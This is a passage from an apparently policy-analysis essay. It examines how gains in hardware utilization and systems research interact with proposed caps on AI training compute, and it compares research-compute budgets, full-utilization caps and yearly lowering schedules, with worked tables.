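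The second model fits history better. Under the square-root rule, 4.5-fold annual growth in computation would have doubled the pace of algorithmic progress every year, making it more than a thousand times faster after a decade, and nothing like that has happened. The indirect effect of better systems is therefore probably smaller than the direct effect they would have under a hardware cap. It could still matter if governments also tried to slow research by limiting chips. In the same model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, or cuts it by about 45% once human researchers are included. A 50% gain in utilization would cancel roughly six months of such a slowdown.

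Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that the effect is modest. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight H100s. The rest differ so widely in their requirements that even doubling a limit on research computation would make few more of them possible, and a 50% gain in utilization would make fewer possible still.

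However, the catalogue counts only the experiments that developers published with a successful idea, while cheaper operations help most with trying and discarding unsuccessful ideas. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations needed also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 by 2028, and the cost of experiments would matter much more to developers.

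Finally, chips can run AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computation used for experiments from the computation used to run AI researchers, and treats both as inputs to better algorithms. Faster kernels increase both. A cap on training runs limits the size of individual experiments, but not the total amount of either kind of computation.

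### Limiting research computation

Governments could deal with extra experiments more directly by limiting the total computation a developer uses for research. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the computation that AI companies use for internal research and development, with a progressive tax below it. Its author prefers this policy to a six-month pause in training runs because the policy targets algorithmic progress.

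Whether higher utilization allows more experiments also depends on the metric. Barnett suggests, as an example, a budget of 10^21 operations a month. The example cluster would use that up in 42 minutes at 40% utilization and in 28 minutes at 60%, and experiments would then have to stop until the next month. If the budget were in chip-hours, the higher utilization would allow 50% more experiments.

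An operation budget would hardly slow systems research. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. One was ZeRO, which splits the data that a chip must store during training across many chips. Its developers needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, but only for short tests. Engineers under an operation budget could therefore keep improving their software, and the improvements would not let anyone run more experiments.

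The budget would also have to cover AI systems that do research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Better software wouldn't make those models more capable, but it would let a company run more copies on the same chips. A limit on the operations the models perform would keep better software from increasing the computation they do.

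### More developers at the limit

Cheaper operations also let more developers train up to the limit. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations, the largest that MIRI's draft permits, costs $1.4 million at 40% utilization and $940,000 at 60%. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the "access effect" and distinguishes it from the "performance effect", in which a developer gets a better model for the same money. An operation cap blocks the performance effect of better systems for developers already at the limit, but not the access effect for everyone else.

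*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will pass fixed thresholds, assuming that no cap exists. This gives some idea of how quickly access can spread. The table shows the median forecasts for the end of each year, with 90% intervals for 2028.

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
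| More than 10^26 operations | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |

The medians are probably too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models.

Hardware and spending drive most of this growth. The forecast starts from the total computation used for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, with the first given three times the weight of the second. The first is 3.4-fold, which combines annual growth in the number of chips (1.35-fold), their efficiency (1.65-fold), and the share of them used for AI (1.5-fold). The second is 6.3-fold, the annual growth in training computation between 2017 and 2023. Kumar and Manning then assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and that each year's largest run uses between 5% and 50% of that share.

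Utilization has no separate term, although the historical 6.3-fold figure would include any past changes in it. At 4.1-fold annual growth, a 50% improvement in utilization adds as much computation as three and a half months of ordinary growth. Even raising utilization from 40% to 100% adds less than eight months' worth. A ban on systems research would therefore only briefly delay the spread of large training runs while companies kept buying more and better chips.

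It is also unclear how much harm wider access does under a cap. If their algorithms are the same, a hundred models trained at the limit are no more capable than one. But inspectors have more sites to visit, and if the limit is too high, more developers could build something dangerous. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators facing too many models could increase their capacity or exempt some models. Only the extra capacity helps with a cap, since an exemption would permit what the cap is supposed to prevent.

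### Caps set at full utilization

Systems research matters most where hardware is the only practical limit. The argument against restricting systems research doesn't apply to the unmonitored clusters in MIRI's draft, which by the draft's calculation would need 730 days to reach the operation limit.

A regulator can remove much of the problem by setting hardware limits as if every chip ran at full speed in its fastest format:

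**allowed chip-hours = target operations / (peak operations per second × 3,600)**

H100s would need 864,000 chip-hours to perform a target of 3.1 × 10^24 operations at their FP16 peak, or 432,000 at their FP8 peak. If the cap is 432,000 chip-hours, no improvement in kernels, networking or reliability could take a run past the target. The only exceptions are methods such as Strassen's, which do the same matrix multiplication with fewer operations, and a small safety margin would cover those.

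Systems research would still let developers do larger training runs, but only up to a size that the regulator has already accepted, so there would be no need to restrict it. However, the cap would be very strict for developers with ordinary software. A developer at 40% utilization in FP16 could perform only 6.2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the target. The cap would also encourage systems research, because a developer could make its run up to five times as large by improving its software.

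The method works less well for small, unmonitored clusters. To be certain that no such cluster could reach 10^24 operations in two years, a regulator would have to limit each one to eight H100s, assuming they run at their FP8 peak. For B200s at their FP4 peak of 9,000 trillion operations per second, the limit would be a single chip, because two could reach 10^24 operations in about 640 days. Governments would then have to keep track of almost every advanced chip.

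A regulator could assume that chips run at less than full speed, since no published run comes close to it. The regulator would then be predicting how fast software can make the chips run, and research that exceeded the predicted speed would weaken the limit. In that case, a government has reason to watch systems research, especially work on low-precision training with a handful of chips.

### Lowering a cap over time

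Larger hardware caps leave more room for adjustment. A regulator can lower the cap as software improves, instead of restricting research or assuming full utilization from the start. *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds must come down as training becomes more efficient, but gives no schedule. The table gives one for the example. It assumes that the best developers' utilization rises by five percentage points a year and that the price of a chip-hour starts at $2 and falls by 10% a year. The last column also offsets a threefold annual improvement in algorithms.

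| Year | Utilization | Run under a fixed cap of 2.16 million chip-hours | Chip-hour cap that holds the run at 3.1 × 10^24 | Spending cap that does the same | Chip-hour cap that also offsets algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.16 million | $4.32 million | 2.16 million |
| 1 | 45% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.92 million | $3.46 million | 640,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.73 million | $2.80 million | 192,000 |
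| 3 | 55% | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.57 million | $2.29 million | 58,000 |
| 4 | 60% | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.44 million | $1.89 million | 18,000 |

The regulator lowers the chip-hour cap by about a tenth each year to offset better systems alone. A perfectly enforced ban on systems research would make these cuts unnecessary, because utilization would stay at 40%. Even with the ban, a spending cap would have to fall from $4.32 million to $2.83 million as chip-hours got cheaper.

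The ban also achieves little if algorithms keep improving. In the last column, it would raise the final cap from about 18,000 to 27,000 chip-hours, which amounts to postponing the schedule by four to five months. A perfectly enforced ban on algorithmic research would raise the cap to 1.44 million. This comparison assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest estimate *The Closing Window* cites. At the highest estimate, 60-fold, the cap would have to fall to 32,000 chip-hours after one year.

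The timing of the cuts also affects developers. MIRI's agreement provides for a review conference every three years, although its technical body could propose changes sooner. If a chip-hour cap stayed at 2.16 million until the first conference, the largest run would grow to 4.2 × 10^24 operations. If the regulator instead set the cap at the year-3 level of 1.57 million from the start, the largest run would at first be only 2.2 × 10^24. Annual cuts agreed in advance would avoid both problems. They would also take effect without a new vote, in which either the United States or China could veto the change.

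A fixed schedule may be wrong, since nobody knows how fast utilization will rise. AI Futures Project proposes minimum allocations of computing that governments would adjust based on measurements of frontier capabilities. A cap adjusted the same way would account for both systems and algorithmic gains. But regulators can measure a model's capabilities only after it has been trained, so they should use measurements to correct a schedule rather than replace it.

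Restricting research would be harder to enforce than lowering a cap. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but warns that this fails if they move to countries that don't cooperate. Systems research is especially easy to hide because it needs so few operations. AI agents can already write competitive attention kernels, and rules for human researchers become much less effective once AI does the research.

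Restricting systems research would also do harm well beyond large training runs. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing AI models, and much of the software that speeds up training also makes those models cheaper to run. Lowering a cap preserves these benefits, though it puts pressure on developers with poor software. If they stayed at 40% utilization, their largest run would shrink by a third over the four years.

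Restricting research has one advantage over lowering a cap. Governments can raise a cap again, but they cannot make engineers forget a published technique. This matters little for a cap on large data centres, because the regulator can always lower it by another tenth. But the regulator can't keep lowering a cap on small clusters, because the smallest ones are too hard to find. For small clusters, the narrower wording of Article VIII is close to right. It restricts training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and it would not restrict most kernels.
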